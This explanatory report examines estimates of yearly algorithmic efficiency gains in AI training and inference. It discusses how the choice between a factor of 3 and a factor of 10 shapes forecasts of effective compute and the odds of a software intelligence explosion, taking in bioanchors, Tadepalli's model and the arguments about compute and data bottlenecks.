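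The threefold gain in inference matches the threefold yearly gain that Ho and colleagues estimated for pre-training only by coincidence, because the two numbers measure different things. If the necessary training compute falls threefold and a developer keeps the ratio of training tokens to parameters fixed, the model becomes √3 times smaller, and each generated token needs only about 1.7 times fewer FLOPs. The other factor of 1.7 in inference has to come from elsewhere, such as distillation, sparser models, smaller caches or higher utilisation. Multiplying the two threefold gains would count the saving from the smaller model twice.

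Although the price of reaching a given score fell, the cost of running frontier models on these benchmarks rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, because the models got larger and reasoned for longer. About half of the measured progress on GPQA-Diamond coincided with higher spending on inference. Some of the apparent improvement in methods therefore came from using more computation per answer.

### A factor of 3 or a factor of 10

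Small disagreements about the yearly rate become enormous in a forecast, because they compound. If physical compute grows 5-fold a year:

| Efficiency gain per year | Growth in effective compute per year | Growth over three years | Years to a million-fold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 1,000 | 6.0 |
| 3 | 15 | 3,375 | 5.1 |
| 10 | 50 | 125,000 | 3.5 |
| 50 | 250 | 15.6 million | 2.5 |

The factor of 3 is Ho and colleagues' estimate, and the others are Anson Ho's later best guess of 10 and the ends of his 80% interval. After three years, the forecasts using factors of 3 and 10 differ 37-fold. But effective compute reaches a million-fold increase only a year and a half later at a factor of 3 than at a factor of 10. If physical compute stopped growing, that gap would widen to 6.6 years, because the increase would take 12.6 years at a factor of 3 and 6 years at a factor of 10.

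Ajeya Cotra's "bioanchors" model estimates when developers will be able to afford the training compute for human-level AI, and its original median was around 2050. According to Epoch AI, the blogger Scott Alexander argued that this may have been more than a decade too late because Cotra had underestimated software progress. She had deliberately lowered her estimate of that progress, partly because gains on benchmarks can overstate gains on practical work.

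The published rates don't fully capture gains from reinforcement learning. Epoch AI lists an estimate that early reasoning models brought a roughly tenfold gain in training efficiency on GPQA and MATH. These models also generate far more tokens per answer, so part of that gain comes from moving compute from training to inference. A forecaster may reasonably include the gain when predicting what the best model can do, but must subtract the extra inference compute when predicting how many copies of it a developer can run.

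### Models of a software intelligence explosion

The essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024) and the scenario *AI 2027* (2025) describe AI progress accelerating sharply once AI systems do the work of AI researchers. If the acceleration could sustain itself without more chips or people, it would be a "software intelligence explosion".

Models of this process usually depend on a parameter r, the return to research. Each time cumulative research effort doubles, efficiency grows by a factor of 2^r. With a fixed number of chips, higher efficiency means more AI research labour. If r is 1.2, a doubling of effort makes that labour 2.3 times as large, so the next doubling of effort takes less time. If r is 0.8, labour grows only 1.7-fold and the next doubling takes longer.

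Since r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort, it depends directly on estimates of algorithmic progress. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, who modelled such an explosion in 2025, pointed out that existing estimates of r use the threefold yearly gain from Ho and colleagues and are therefore probably too low. Epoch AI says that a tenfold yearly gain would raise them several-fold, but the increase should be smaller. Growth rates are logarithmic, so if research effort grew at the same speed as before, r would rise by a factor of ln 10 ÷ ln 3, or about 2.1.

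The threefold gain excludes faster kernels and more efficient decoding, but the number of AI researchers that a fixed set of chips can run depends on inference efficiency. Gundlach and colleagues call progress in inference efficiency central to models such as the one from the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, models capability and efficiency separately. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much research it does per unit of inference compute on those tasks. He uses "effective compute" to mean the amount of AI research labour that the chips supply, not training compute. Earlier models, including the AI Futures Project's, measure research with a single number, which implies that enough copies of a weak researcher can replace any strong one.

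Research needs many different tasks, so the ones that only people can do limit its output. Tadepalli's formulas, with his value of 0.61 for how easily tasks substitute for one another, imply that unlimited AI labour would raise research output to at most 5.9 times what the human researchers would produce alone if AI can do half of all tasks. If AI can do 90% of them, the limit is about 370 times.

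Faster decoding raises efficiency in this model, but research output rises by a smaller factor than decoding speed. If AI can do half the tasks and supplies twice as much labour as the human staff, research output is 2.7 times what the humans would produce alone. If a smaller cache then lets the same chips generate four times as many tokens, AI labour rises to 8 times the human staff's, but research output rises only to 4.1 times the humans-only level, about 1.5 times what it was before the speedup.

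An explosion requires the returns to both efficiency and capability to exceed 1. Tadepalli estimates 1.07 for efficiency (95% interval 0.45 to 2.52) and 3.45 for capability (0.60 to 8.22). In simulations that vary all the uncertain inputs, 49% of the draws end in an explosion. The share is zero among the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress and 85% among the fifth with the fastest. Knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than knowing all the other inputs together would.

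He gives half the weight in his efficiency rate to an estimate of 3.22-fold a year from inference prices, so the forecast includes gains from kernels, caches and distillation. Distillation is less of a problem here than in estimates of frontier training, because a small model that has learned a research task from a larger one supplies more labour per chip. But gains from higher utilisation end once arithmetic limits the speed, so a past trend that includes them may overstate the future rate.

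### Does software progress need more training compute?

Most of these models assume that progress comes from research effort, sometimes combined with compute for experiments. Epoch AI objects that much of the measured progress may have come from scaling up a few innovations whose advantage grows with training compute, such as the transformer. If so, the models attribute gains from larger training runs to research effort. In a software intelligence explosion, compute is fixed, so that source of progress would end.

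Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) gives a rough estimate of this effect. If algorithmic progress were half as fast with constant training compute, r would also halve, which "could very plausibly block a software intelligence explosion". The change from a factor of 3 to a factor of 10 raises r about 2.1 times, so the two changes together would leave r almost unchanged. Tadepalli's 49% doesn't account for this objection because his model doesn't include limits on training or experiment compute.

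The LSTM experiments by Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues suggest an even larger reduction. Holding compute at 10¹⁶ FLOPs lowered the yearly gain from 2.1-fold to 1.3-fold, which cuts the growth rate by almost two-thirds. But this comparison may understate the gains possible in an explosion, because compute would be fixed at the level of the largest data centres rather than at 10¹⁶ FLOPs, and a new method that works best at large scale could show its full advantage immediately.

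AI systems that do research might find such methods, or many smaller improvements that help equally at every scale. Anson Ho, who wrote the Epoch AI article, can't rule this out but thinks it is probably hard, because human researchers would otherwise have found more of them already. That argument is weaker if the AI systems are much more capable than human researchers, or far more numerous.

Another reply is that much of the progress came from better data, which may depend less on training compute. Patel and Han's experiments support the claim about data's contribution for small models, but the benefit could shrink with scale. Better data has so far come largely from people, through existing text and paid experts. Once AI systems surpass those experts, the systems will have to produce better examples than any person could.

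Forethought expects this to slow an explosion without stopping it. If successive stages of progress would have taken 12, 6 and 3 months, making each 50% longer gives 18, 9 and 4.5 months, so progress still accelerates. This result depends on the extra difficulty being the same at every stage. If good data became harder to produce with each stage, the delays would grow and could cancel the acceleration.

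Ho lowered his estimate of the chance of an explosion, but he doesn't think the compute bottleneck is strong enough to rule one out. He sees about a 15% chance of a roughly 100,000-fold gain from software in a single year.
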